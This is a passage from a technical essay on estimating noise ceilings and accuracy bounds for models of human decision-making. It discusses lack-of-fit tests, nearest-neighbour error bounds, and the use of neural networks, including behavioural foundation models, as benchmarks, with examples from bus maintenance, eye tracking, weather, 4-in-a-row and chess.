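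Suppose a two-parameter model has a total squared error of 300 on 200 decisions in 50 contexts, and variation within contexts accounts for 150 of it. The pure error is 150/(200 − 50) = 1 per degree of freedom, and the lack of fit is 150/(50 − 2) = 3.1. F is therefore 3.1, which means the model is missing something systematic.

When no inputs recur exactly, statisticians group similar ones into clusters of near-replicates. Christensen (1989), in *Lack-of-Fit Tests Based on Near or Exact Replicates*, turned an earlier approximate test based on such clusters into an exact one. He distinguished misfit between clusters from misfit within a cluster. For example, a model misfits between clusters if it is wrong about busy junctions as a whole, and within a cluster if it is wrong about how behaviour changes from one busy junction to a slightly busier one. Some mixtures of the two cannot be detected,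 so a model can pass the test and still be wrong.

In *Maximin Clusters for Near-Replicate Regression Lack of Fit Tests*, Miller, Neill and Sherfey (1998) note that the test's properties depend on the clusters and propose a rule for choosing them by statistical power. Joglekar (1989) also questions the common practice of forming groups with arbitrary cut-offs in *Lack-of-Fit Testing When Replicates are Not Available*. Bedrick and Christensen (1999) found in *The effect of nonnormality on near-replicate lack-of-fit tests* that heavy-tailed errors can make the test reject correct models too often when there are many clusters. Drivers who mostly make small corrections and occasionally swerve would produce errors like these.

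The same tools can also help with dependent decisions. Christensen and Bedrick (1997), in *Testing the independence assumption in linear models*, use near-replicate tests to check whether a model's errors are independent. This is worth checking before interpreting agreement between neighbours as predictability.

### From the nearest neighbour to a bound on accuracy

The simplest predictor based on matching finds the most similar recorded context and guesses the action taken there. Cover and Hart (1967) proved in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* that, with unlimited data, this rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible predictor. Half the rule's error rate in that limit is therefore a lower bound on the error rate of any model.

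With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour's context is practically identical to the one in question, so the rule errs exactly as often as two independent decisions in the same context differ. Call this rate R, and let e be the error rate of the best predictor, which always guesses the most common action. That action has probability 1 − e. The other C − 1 actions share the remaining e, and their squared probabilities sum to at least e²/(C − 1). Therefore

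R = 1 − Σ p(a)² ≤ 1 − (1 − e)² − e²/(C − 1) = 2e − [C/(C − 1)] e²

Solving for e gives a lower bound on the best error rate, and subtracting that from 1 gives

accuracy ceiling ≤ 1 − R / (1 + √(1 − CR/(C − 1)))

The inequality still holds after averaging over contexts with different amounts of noise. With two actions and R = 0.32, the bound is 0.80, the same value the two-choice formula gives for repeated scenes. With the five actions of the road-crossing task, it is 0.82. The nearest-neighbour rule is itself a predictor with an accuracy of 0.68, so the ceiling must lie between 0.68 and 0.82.

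In *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) used this bound to build a tool that estimates whether a target accuracy is realistic before anyone spends money on training. In the group's earlier comparison of methods on real image and text datasets, this simple estimator matched or outperformed all the others. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) uses the bound in computer security to calculate an upper limit on how well any eavesdropper could use someone's encrypted traffic to guess which website they are visiting.

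The theorem's guarantee does not extend to real datasets, however, because they are finite. If the nearest neighbours are too far away, the rule makes extra errors and R is too high. Suppose mismatches raise it from 0.32 to 0.40 in the road-crossing task. The upper bound on accuracy then falls from 0.82 to 0.77, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that a model scoring 0.79 had exceeded the maximum possible accuracy. In the security case, the same mistake would make a defence look safer than it is.

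Gottschling and colleagues solve an easier problem that avoids the infinite-data condition. They group similar inputs within a fixed threshold, treat each group as if its members shared one input, and calculate limits on how well any predictor could do on that constructed dataset. If K is the average disagreement between two members of a group, the best accuracy lies between 1 − K and 1 − K/2. A group in which eight people go and two wait has 16 disagreeing pairs out of 45, so K is 0.36 and the limits are 0.64 and 0.82. Always guessing "go" scores 0.80, which falls between them.

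These limits are exact only for the constructed dataset, and Gottschling and colleagues stress that they depend on the distance measure and the thresholds. Their procedure also groups examples with similar outcomes, in case the recorded input is faulty. That makes sense for noisy sensors, but for human decisions it would inflate the ceiling by adding pairs chosen because their outcomes agree. A researcher studying human decisions should therefore match on contexts alone.

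### Bus engines

In the 1980s, economists were comparing a reward model with a ceiling derived from matched states. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust modelled Zurcher as weighing the cost of a new engine against running costs that rise with mileage, and inferred those costs from his decisions. The data covered 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions.

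Rust divided mileage since the last replacement into 90 bins of 5,000 miles and treated all decisions in a bin as having the same state. Predicting each bin's observed replacement rate gives a log-likelihood of −261.6, the highest that any model based on binned mileage could reach on these data. The model with linearly rising costs reached −300.3. Per decision, the model's log loss is 0.037 nats and the apparent ceiling is 0.032.

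The bins are narrow compared with the roughly 200,000 miles that an engine typically lasted, so mismatches probably matter little. The shortage of decisions matters far more, since Rust's tables list only 60 replacements for these buses, fewer than the number of bins. A model that gave every bus the same monthly chance of replacement would score about −354.5, so by the apparent ceiling the straight-line model is 58% complete. But the ceiling is a plug-in estimate, fitted and scored on the same data. As a rule of thumb, each unnecessary parameter raises the log-likelihood by about half a unit by chance. The binned estimate has 89 more cost parameters than the straight-line model, so if they were all unnecessary, we would expect a gap of about 44.5 units by chance, which is more than the actual gap of 38.6.

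The straight-line model could therefore be essentially complete. The rule of thumb is rough with so few replacements, but Rust's formal test was consistent with it and rejected none of the cost functions he tried. Wider bins would reduce overfitting but make the matched states less similar. All matching methods involve this trade-off, and a researcher can manage it by choosing the bin width that best predicts decisions left out of the estimate.

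### Eye movements

Researchers who study where people look have spent years on that choice of width. They can show many people the same picture, so the context recurs exactly, but two people almost never look at exactly the same point. They therefore smooth over the action instead of the state. They place a small bell-shaped bump, or kernel, on every point where other people looked and add the bumps to get a probability for each location. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues for treating such an estimate as a gold standard and scoring models by how much of its information they capture.

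The width of the bumps is usually set by convention at about one degree of visual angle. Bumps that are too wide blur real structure and lower the ceiling, and models eventually began to score above it. In *Raising the Ceiling*, Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026) replaced the fixed width with one that narrows where many people look and widens where few do. They also mixed in a general tendency to look at the centre, a small uniform probability, and the predictions of DeepGaze MSDB, a leading model. They tuned the mixture separately for each image to predict where people left out of the estimate looked.

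On the COCO-Freeview benchmark, DeepGaze MSDB scored 1.07 bits per fixation, which is above the old ceiling of 0.87 but below the new one of 1.14. The ceiling rose much more on a video dataset, from 2.00 bits to 3.05, so the best model's score of 1.91 went from 96% of the ceiling to 63%. The adaptive width helped even on a dataset with 200 viewers per image, so a shortage of viewers can't have been the only problem with the old method.

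Because the new ceiling includes DeepGaze MSDB as a component, it could hardly fall far below that model, so its position above the model is weak evidence that it is high enough. Agrawal and colleagues reply that the component adds knowledge from other images and is never given the fixation it has to predict. They also tune the mixture on the same held-out score that they report, which may make the ceiling slightly too high. The viewer being predicted must still be left out of the estimate. When the researchers included each viewer's own fixations, the ceiling rose by a further 0.30 to 0.35 bits, purely because the estimate was predicting points it already contained.

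### Weather, and the problem of dimension

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of weather records for pairs of days with nearly the same weather. He wanted to see how quickly similar states of the atmosphere grow apart, since this limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Dockery (1972) describes the search in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a thesis Lorenz supervised. Lorenz compared states from similar times of year but different years, which kept the pairs independent. Among more than 400,000 pairs, he found no truly good match. The closest pair differed by more than half the average difference between pairs, and he estimated that finding a pair that differed by only half the average would take 140 years of data.

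Lorenz had no close pairs, so he extrapolated from the closest ones he had. Differences between them doubled in about eight days, and a quadratic growth law implied that much smaller differences would double in 2.5 days. Dockery did the same with 100 photographs of water flowing in a heated, rotating pan, and extrapolation reduced his doubling time from 6.6 simulated days to 1.7. In both cases extrapolation shortened the doubling time by a factor of three or four, and most of that change came from the assumed law, which couldn't be checked without closer pairs.

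The reason for the lack of matches became clear later. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances*, credit a 1994 analysis by Van den Dool, which showed that the wait for a good match grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is the main objection to matching human trajectories too. If n states are spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, a smaller cube must have a volume of 1/n to contain one of them on average. Its sides have length n^(−1/d), which shows how thinly the states are spread. For 100,000 states:

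| Dimensions | Side of the smaller cube | Distance to tenth neighbour relative to first | Data needed to halve neighbour distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 3.2 times | 4 times as much |
| 11 | 0.35 | 1.23 times | 2,048 times as much |
| 113 | 0.90 | 1.02 times | about 10³⁴ times as much |

Each state in the road-crossing task has 113 measurements. If these varied independently, the task would belong in the last row. A cube would then have to span 90% of the range of every measurement to hold one state on average, and a state's nearest neighbour would be about three quarters as far away as a state picked at random. Matched pairs would be only somewhat more similar than random pairs, and the estimated ceiling would fall towards what someone could predict from overall action frequencies alone.

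Extrapolating to zero distance can't fix this. The third column follows from Platzer and colleagues' result that the distance to the kth neighbour grows roughly as k^(1/d). In 113 dimensions, the squared distances to the first and tenth neighbours in a Gamma test would differ by only about 4%. The line fitted to the ten points would have to extend about 24 times their range to reach zero, so a tiny error in its slope would swamp the noise estimate.

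The problem appears in simulations with far fewer than 113 dimensions. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) reports one set of test problems in which, with 2,500 examples per class, the error range of the best nearest-neighbour estimator was almost four times as wide with 14 features as with two. Increasing the examples per class from 1,000 to 2,500 narrowed the range for 14 features by only a quarter.

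### Counting the dimensions that matter

Supporters of matching can reply that real states don't fill the cube, so the closeness of matches depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which states vary. If cars keep to their lanes and hold steady speeds, a few of the 113 measurements determine most of the others, and the states lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. With 100,000 states and an intrinsic dimension of 5, a cube that holds one state on average would have sides of only 0.1.

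A researcher can estimate the intrinsic dimension, d, by counting neighbours. Doubling the search radius multiplies the count by about 2^d, so if the count rises from 10 to 80, d is about 3. Platzer and colleagues use a refined version that gives each state its own local dimension. For Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, the average local dimension is 2.06.

Meteorologists have had some success with this approach. They now usually cut the number of dimensions as far as possible before searching, and today's larger archives often give them good matches. Ghil and Robertson (2002), in *"Waves" vs. "particles" in the atmosphere's phase space*, note that some broad patterns of flow recur every 10 to 50 days even though the details don't. Forecasters who required similar weather only within about 900 kilometres of the target, instead of across a hemisphere, usually found several matches.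 By analogy, someone crossing a road probably responds to only the nearest few cars.

But this success is evidence only about weather. Finding a low intrinsic dimension in one road-crossing simulator wouldn't show that city driving has one too. The dimension can also vary within a dataset, since a crowded junction has more independent parts than an empty road. Small measurement errors raise the measured dimension at short distances, where extrapolation needs good data. Dropping measurements can reduce the dimension, but if those measurements influenced people's choices, their influence will look like noise.

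Renggli and colleagues face the same trade-off with images and text. They run the nearest-neighbour bound on many different learned representations of the data and keep the lowest error estimate, because poor representations generally make the error look too high. With limited data, however, the lowest of many noisy estimates may be low by luck, which would inflate the ceiling. A researcher using this method on trajectories could choose the representation on half of them and estimate the ceiling on the other half. Before extrapolating, the researcher could also check how much farther away the tenth neighbour is than the first. If the difference is only a few per cent, the data contain almost no information about what happens at distance zero.

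## The case for using a flexible predictor as the benchmark

With a fixed similarity rule, the researcher chooses how much each measurement in a state counts. With 113 measurements, most of the distance between two states may come from cars that the pedestrian never looked at. A neural network instead learns how much each measurement should count. Training adjusts the network's parameters when it gives a low probability to the action someone took, so measurements that help predict actions gain influence on its output and the rest lose it. The trained network can then predict an action in a state nobody has recorded, because it has learned from many states that resemble the new one in the ways that matter for prediction.

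A researcher who uses the network's held-out score as the benchmark for a reward model also knows in which direction that benchmark errs.

### A floor under the ceiling

A trained network's expected held-out log loss equals the conditional entropy plus D, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's action probabilities and the network's. Because D can't be negative, the network's expected fit is a lower bound on the noise ceiling. Its expected accuracy is likewise a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling.

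This floor also says something definite about a reward model. If the reward model and the network receive the same inputs, the conditional entropy cancels from the difference between their losses:

reward model's loss − network's loss = D(reward model) − D(network) ≤ D(reward model)

A reward model whose loss is 0.2 nats per step higher than the network's is missing at least 0.2 nats per step of predictable behaviour. Calculating completeness with the network's loss in place of the ceiling gives an upper limit on the reward model's true completeness. Equal losses are much less informative, because both models may have reached the ceiling or missed the same pattern.

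The guarantee holds only if the test trajectories play no part in training and there are enough of them that chance has little effect on the result. Steps within a trajectory are correlated, so researchers should calculate the uncertainty across people or whole trajectories. Treating 5,000 steps from ten people as 5,000 independent observations would make the floor seem far more certain than it is.

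### Ten million games of 4-in-a-row

The largest early test of this approach, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023), analysed 10,874,547 games of 4-in-a-row played on mobile devices. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one connects four. About 1.2 million people made 82.8 million moves against a computer opponent. The game has roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, and most positions beyond the early game occurred only once in the data.

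The researchers wanted to know how good their planning model was. It scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and looks ahead along the most promising lines of play. It prunes moves that lead to low scores and omits some features at random, which produces human-like mistakes. Van Opheusden and colleagues had tested the model against alternatives in earlier work, but such a comparison shows only which candidate is best. An absolute test of fit also has to show how much predictable behaviour the best candidate fails to predict.

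For that test, Kuperwajs and colleagues trained 25 networks on 90% of the games and kept 5% for tuning and 5% for the final test. Each network received the current board and gave a probability for every open square. The networks ranged from 5 to 80 layers and from 200 to 4,000 units per layer, and the researchers kept enlarging them until the fit to the test games stopped improving.

The largest network had a log loss of 1.87 nats per move and an accuracy of 41.71%, compared with 2.17 nats and 34.88% for the planning model. These losses are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 6.5 squares for the network and 8.8 for the planning model. Guessing evenly among all the open squares would give a log loss of about 3.3 nats, so the planning model is at most about 80% complete.

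The network also helped the researchers find what the model was missing. They first looked at the moves the model predicted worst. In most of these, people had overlooked an immediate win or played somewhere apparently at random, and the network usually failed to predict them too. The model preferred a different move from the person's in 2,698,483 test positions, and a researcher reading through them would have spent most of the time on unpredictable mistakes.

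Comparing the model with the network filters these mistakes out. Kuperwajs and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities for each position, then inspected the positions with the largest divergences by hand. In one group of positions, the opponent was about to win. People usually blocked, as the network predicted, but the planning model attacked elsewhere. A blocking move at the edge of the board often creates no useful pattern, so the model gave it a low score and pruned it before searching far enough ahead to find the loss. The researchers added a weight for immediate threats, which kept blocking moves in the search.

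The blocking revision was their best. It recovered about 0.031 of the 0.300 nats between model and network, leaving about nine tenths of the known gap. An earlier change, a preference for opening in the corners, had brought a much smaller gain. A later one, which gave value to patterns that no longer had room to become four in a row, didn't improve on the blocking revision. Researchers can use the network to find where their model is wrong, but they still have to think of a mechanism that would correct it.

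### Why a plateau is not an upper limit

Kuperwajs and colleagues treated the plateau as a reasonable upper bound on how well any model could do, but it shows only that larger networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the same games, stop improving. D may have stopped falling well before it reached zero.

A player is in a maze with a door on one side and a key on the other. A player who has the key heads for the door 90% of the time, and one who doesn't heads for the key 90% of the time. The door is on the left in half the mazes, and the player has the key half the time, independently of where the door is. The conditional entropy of the player's direction is 0.33 nats. A predictor that can only add up separate effects of the door's position and of having the key gives each direction a probability of one half, because neither has an effect on average. Its log loss is 0.69 nats.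 More data will not lower that loss, and checking the predictor's averages will not reveal the problem, since players do go left half the time.

Networks can represent combinations like this one, but they may take a long time to find them. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses an extreme case called sparse parity, in which the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones among 4 particular digits, hidden in a set of 40, is odd or even. The answer is perfectly predictable, but a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, so a researcher who stopped training then would conclude that the answers were random.

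Human play is probably not much like sparse parity, and the 4-in-a-row plateau has some independent support. In *Learning how Humans Learn to Play Board Games with GPT-4IAR*, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also predicted about 41% of moves when given only the current board. Agreement between two different designs is better evidence than agreement among 25 sizes of one design. The transformer reached 48% when it also received the player's earlier moves, but extra inputs raise the ceiling, so this doesn't mean the first networks fell short of theirs.

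A more direct check would use the opening move. People always moved first, so every game began with a person facing an empty board, and the frequencies of first moves give the entropy of that choice almost exactly. If the network's loss on first moves were clearly higher than this entropy, its predictions would be below the ceiling in the one position where the ceiling is easy to measure.

### Testing the benchmark on simulated people

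In a simulation, the researcher knows how noisy each agent is and can check how closely a network estimates that noise. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, simulated 300 agents on the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards. Each first-stage option usually leads to the same one of two second-stage choices, and the second choice may earn a reward. A third of the agents learned from rewards and planned ahead, another third repeated earlier choices out of habit, and the rest favoured one hand in a pattern that alternated from trial to trial.

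The researchers fitted five models to each agent: the three that had generated the data, a logistic regression on past trials, and a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next. For all three kinds of agent, the recurrent network predicted held-out trials better than every model except the one that had generated the agent's choices.

Ger and colleagues then imagined a laboratory that knew only one of the three models and had to decide, for each agent, whether that model was wrong. The laboratory would suspect its model whenever the network predicted better. This rule classified 86% of agents correctly, compared with 70% when logistic regression replaced the network. The test was favourable, though, because they had pre-trained the network on 200 other agents of the same three kinds. The network had already seen examples of the behaviour that the laboratory supposedly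 didn't know about, and nobody can arrange that for an undiscovered mechanism.

Ger and colleagues proposed a second measure of noise. A network trained for too long starts to memorise random details of its training data, so researchers commonly stop when its score on separate validation data is best. This point should come sooner for noisier behaviour, which offers less to learn. In the simulations, the number of training rounds before stopping correlated with each agent's true noise, with magnitudes of 0.67, 0.74 and 0.62 for the three kinds of agent. The measure can rank people by noisiness if they supply equal amounts of data to identical networks, but it isn't a ceiling because it has no conversion into nats or accuracy.

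Both measures agreed when applied to 54 real people. The usual theoretical model predicted choices less well for people with lower IQ scores. The network improved on that model by a similar amount whatever a person's IQ, and its training stopped earlier for people with lower scores. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that people with lower scores chose more noisily and that the theoretical model was no more wrong for them than for others.

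The peer reviewers of Ger and colleagues were not fully persuaded. One objected that the method assumes the network captures all the structure in a person's behaviour, which is probably false when that behaviour depends on events many trials back. A person who consistently followed a complicated rule would then look noisy. The other thought the simulated agents were too easy to tell apart, since two of the three kinds behaved very unlike people. This reviewer also noted that the network can't learn a pattern that occurs in the test data but not in training, and that the human analysis needed pre-training data from more than 500 other people, which few laboratories have.

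*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question with far more data. In its task, 1,392 people chose between two slot machines after four practice plays in which the machine was chosen for them. They then had either one free choice or six. When six choices remain, exploring is worthwhile, and the first free choice becomes more erratic. The study examined whether this variation was random or followed a pattern that the standard model missed.

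Seven types of network, which also received each person's identity, had log losses between 0.426 and 0.477, compared with 0.543 for the standard model. So the standard model had missed a good deal. But the networks' accuracy still fell from 81.9% when one choice remained to 75.9% when six did. This drop of 6.0 percentage points is almost the same as the standard model's drop of 6.1 when that model was fitted to each person. Despite their title, Luo and colleagues accept that the drop alone doesn't establish true randomness, because nobody recorded where people were looking or how bored they were.

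Their results also suggest that some networks were below the ceiling. Networks given only the current game, without the person's identity, averaged 81.1% and 73.1% in the two conditions. Networks also given information from earlier games averaged 78.4% and 73.0%. Extra information can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so the second group didn't make full use of its inputs, unless its test games happened to be harder.

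### Extrapolating the learning curve

If a network is still improving as its training data grow, a researcher can try to work out where it would end up. Held-out loss often falls roughly as

L(n) = E + B n^(−b)

where n is the amount of training data, E is the loss that the curve approaches, and B and b describe how far above E it starts and how fast it falls. Training on three nested subsets is enough to solve for E. Suppose the losses are 1.10, 1.00 and 0.95 at n, 4n and 16n. The first fourfold increase gains 0.10 and the second gains 0.05, so each gain is half the one before, and b is 0.5. The gains still to come are 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.05. E is therefore 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

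The estimate of E is sensitive to small errors in the loss. A last loss of 0.96 would give an E of 0.93, while 0.94 would give 0.85. Researchers should therefore use more than three sizes and repeat the training several times at each. The curve may also have the wrong shape, as it would for sparse parity, where an early section is flat and shows no sign of the later fall. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* presents a more flexible formula that extrapolates that case accurately, but it averages more than 100 training runs for each data point.

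Even a perfect extrapolation gives the limit for only one family of predictors with one set of inputs. In the maze, the predictor that adds up separate effects has an E of 0.69, while a network that can combine the door and the key has an E of 0.33. Without information about whether the player has the key, the network's E is also 0.69. Its learning curve could then look identical to the first predictor's, but 0.69 is the true conditional entropy given the network's inputs, whereas the first predictor has that E because it cannot combine the door and the key.

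Extrapolation also loses the guarantee that the estimate won't be better than the ceiling allows. A trained network's observed loss has that guarantee, apart from sampling error, but an extrapolated E is a forecast and can easily fall below the conditional entropy. Researchers should report both, and call only the observed loss a floor.

### Behavioural foundation models

Training a new network for every experiment takes a lot of data, so some researchers instead further train a language model on human choices from many experiments. The best-known example, Centaur (2025), has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Its training set, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text.

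Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and proposed using them to estimate noise ceilings. They focused on eight models that could read equally long records and had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On new participants in familiar experiments, all eight had log losses between 0.509 and 0.537, and their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. Increasing model size more than 20-fold therefore improved predictions very little, as one would expect near a ceiling.

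More data also brought smaller and smaller gains. Successive doublings of the training set lowered the loss of Oh and Gobet's largest model by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and then 0.008 nats. The gains thus halved over three doublings. If they keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining gains add up to about 0.03 nats, slightly more than the spread among the eight models. Extrapolating from the last two gains alone gives about 0.06. Oh and Gobet conclude that more participants of the same kind would add little, but these estimates, though rough because they come from rounded numbers, suggest that the best model was still some way from its own limit.

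The training method also affected the results. Oh and Gobet kept the original language models fixed and trained a small add-on of adjustable capacity for each. Quadrupling that capacity brought the smallest of the eight models from 0.528 to 0.513, close to the largest one's 0.509, so the narrow band partly reflects the add-on capacity they chose. All the models also learned by imitating the next choice, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the limit may come from this method rather than from the data.

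The same eight models showed no sign of a plateau on 18 experiments from outside the training set. Their losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Oh and Gobet therefore trust the models as ceiling estimators only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101. For a new experiment, the held-out score is still a valid lower bound on the ceiling, but the bound may be very low. A benchmark for drivers or pedestrians would require training on driving or walking data.

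Critics of Centaur have argued that it ignores the task and continues patterns in people's past choices. Oh and Gobet tested this by replacing the details of what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "some points". Performance fell below chance, so the models relied on those details. The test doesn't show how well a model could predict people's choices from their past choices alone, because these models were trained on full descriptions and tested on altered ones. To measure that, a researcher would train a new model on past choices only.

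Any predictor that uses only the stated inputs can set the floor, regardless of how it achieves its score. But when the network is compared with a reward model, part of the gap between them comes from a difference in information if the network can use past choices and the reward model can't.

### When data are scarce

Most trajectory datasets are much smaller than the 4-in-a-row collection. With little data, a flexible network memorises noise, its held-out loss rises, and the floor it sets on the noise ceiling becomes too low to be useful. Luo and colleagues ran one analysis on only the first game each person played, which left about 140 games for testing. The networks averaged 82.8% accuracy when one choice remained and 75.3% when six did. The standard model, with three adjustable parameters for each condition, scored 88.1% and 76.7%. With so few test games, the difference could be due to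 chance, but the networks no longer had an advantage.

A reward model can beat a network on larger datasets too. In the visual search study by Yang and colleagues, the inverse reinforcement learning model produced more human-like scanpaths than behavioural cloning did. The reward model may still be below the ceiling. The floor is the best held-out score that any predictor achieves, including the reward model, so a network that scores lower adds no information about the ceiling.

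Mixing the two predictors often raises the floor with little extra work. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to the action someone took at one step and 0.3 at the next, while the reward model gives 0.3 and then 0.9. Each has an average loss of 0.65 nats. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.6 at both steps and a loss of 0.51. Because the logarithm is concave, a mixture's loss is never higher than the average of the separate losses with the same weights. If the mixture clearly beats the reward model on test data, the reward model is missing something, even if the network alone scores worse.

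Pre-training on a related dataset also helps, as it did for Ger and colleagues. Before relying on any network, a researcher can use the fitted reward model to simulate as many trajectories as the real dataset contains, then train the network on them. Because the true action probabilities are known for simulated trajectories, the researcher can measure D directly. If the network falls 0.15 nats short on these, it could easily fall that far short on real ones. Success on simulated trajectories is less reassuring, since real behaviour may be harder to learn.

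### Leakage between training and test trajectories

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test answers. It inflates the estimated ceiling, so the network's score is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true ceiling. Trajectories are especially prone to leakage because neighbouring steps are so similar.

In a hypothetical dataset, drivers toss a fair coin at each junction to decide whether to brake, then stick to the decision for ten recorded steps. The predictor receives the driver's position and the surrounding traffic but not the driver's speed or earlier actions, so the conditional entropy is 0.69 nats. A researcher randomly assigns 90% of all steps to training. For any test step, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the other nine steps from the same decision are all missing from the training set. A network that memorises traffic scenes can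 therefore look up the result of nearly every coin toss, and its test loss will be close to zero.

The remedy is to keep each trajectory within a single data split, as Kuperwajs and colleagues did with games. They also found nearly identical scores on their validation and test games and took this as evidence against overfitting. That comparison can't detect leakage, because leakage would improve both scores equally. The risk was small in their study, since the network's only input was the board, which gave it little chance of identifying players from the training games.

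Leakage can be subtler than a shared trajectory. Researchers often rescale inputs by their average and spread, and calculating these from the full dataset gives the network some information about the test set. Luo and colleagues used only training games for this step. Choosing the best of many networks by their test scores also leaks information, which is harmless with half a million test games but not with eight test maps. The text used to pretrain a language model may also include published data from the same experiments.

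Even when each trajectory is kept whole, the data can be split by person or by map. If every pedestrian crosses the same 40 maps, a network tested on new people can use what others did at the same spot. Testing it on new maps removes that information, so it has to rely on more general patterns and will usually score lower. Either split is valid, but the reward model and the network have to be tested on the same one, or the gap between their scores will partly reflect how familiar the maps were.

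## The case that the ceiling depends on what the predictor is told

Suppose a driver turns left at a junction every weekday to go to work, and right every Saturday and Sunday to visit her parents. A predictor that receives only the junction and the traffic can do no better than always guessing left, which is wrong two days in seven. A predictor that also receives the day of the week is never wrong. The driver's behavior is the same for both predictors, so the noise for the first must come from the missing input.

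Taken to its limit, this argument implies that noise is just whatever the context leaves out. An analyst can always add another input, such as the driver's destination, how tired she is, or her brain activity a second before she turns. Each may make her more predictable, and nothing in the data shows where to stop. On this view, a dataset has a different noise ceiling for each set of inputs, and none of them is the true one.

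### What an extra input is worth

Let A be the action, S the state and Z an extra input, such as the person's identity. Then

H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z) = I(A;Z|S)

H(A|S) is the conditional entropy of the action given the state alone, and H(A|S,Z) is the conditional entropy once Z is known as well. I(A;Z|S), the conditional mutual information, is how much Z reveals about the action beyond what the state already reveals, in nats per step. Written out, it is

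I(A;Z|S) = Σ p(s,z) Σ p(a|s,z) ln [p(a|s,z) / p(a|s)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities for people with a particular Z and those for everyone in that state. It can't be negative, so adding Z as an input never lowers the noise ceiling. Adding Z leaves the log-loss ceiling unchanged only if Z makes no difference to what people do in any state.

If two people face the same choice equally often, and one always picks the first option while the other always picks the second, each option has a pooled probability of one half. H(A|S) is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the accuracy ceiling is 50%. When the predictor is also given the person's identity, H(A|S,Z) is 0 and the ceiling rises to 100%, so identity provides 0.69 nats of information about the choice. If both people instead chose by tossing fair coins, the pooled ceiling would be the same,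 but identity would provide no information.

A predictor can use a person's earlier choices in place of their identity. If each of the two people chooses ten times, a predictor given earlier choices but no names loses 0.69 nats on each person's first choice and nothing on the other nine. More generally, suppose a predictor has a good model of each of n people but isn't told which one it is predicting. It can start with equal weights on the n models and shift weight towards those that predict well. The probability it gives to the whole record is the average of the n models' probabilities, so it is at least 1/n of the correct model's. Its total loss therefore exceeds the correct model's by at most ln n, however long the record. For 400 people, that limit is about 6 nats.

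Because inputs overlap like this, their combined value isn't the sum of their separate values. When people make opposite choices, their names add almost nothing once the predictor has the history. Inputs can also be useful only in combination. If one person always repeats their last action and another always switches, neither the last action nor the name alone helps to predict the next action, but together they determine it.

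### Skill, history and identity in chess

Chess researchers have tested several of these inputs on real decisions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, nine networks that predict human moves on the website Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games by players in one narrow rating band. The network trained on players rated about 1900 predicted 46% of the moves of weaker players, rated about 1100. The network trained on that weaker group predicted over 50%, according to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020). Adding the previous 12 moves to the input, six by each player, improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

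People's moves depend partly on how the position arose, even though a perfect player would need almost nothing beyond the current position and a few details such as castling rights. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests Maia-3, a newer family of networks that receives both players' ratings. The largest, with 79 million parameters, predicted 57.1% of moves in a test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 55.9% for the previous best system. To isolate the effect of history, the paper also compares versions with 5 million parameters trained on different numbers of past positions. Their accuracy was 54.0% with no past positions, 55.4% with seven and still 55.4% with 31.

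History helped most with weak players, and its benefit shrank steadily as ratings rose. Larger networks instead helped most with strong players. Accuracy seems to saturate at around 50% for low and intermediate ratings, and Monroe and colleagues suggest this is because weak play is simple but inconsistent. They argue that a better model has more to learn from strong play, which is consistent but sophisticated.

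The researchers infer this split between inherent and reducible uncertainty from how accuracy changed with skill, history and network size. They did not measure how often a player who meets the same position twice makes the same move, so the plateau could mean that weak players are inconsistent, or that networks of this design miss whatever makes those players predictable. The positions that recur most are openings, which they left out of the test set because players memorise them.

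The 1.4-point gain also doesn't measure exactly how much history raises the ceiling. Each score is only a lower bound on its ceiling, so the difference between the scores can be larger or smaller than the difference between the ceilings. The small networks clearly scored below their ceilings, since the largest network gained another 1.7 points from the same inputs. The version with no past positions also lacked castling rights, which are part of the current state, so a little of the gain may come from adding them rather than from history.

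Monroe and colleagues think history helps by revealing something about the player. If so, 31 positions should reveal more than seven, but using 31 brought no improvement over seven, at least in a network of this size. Perhaps the recent moves instead show what the player is planning.

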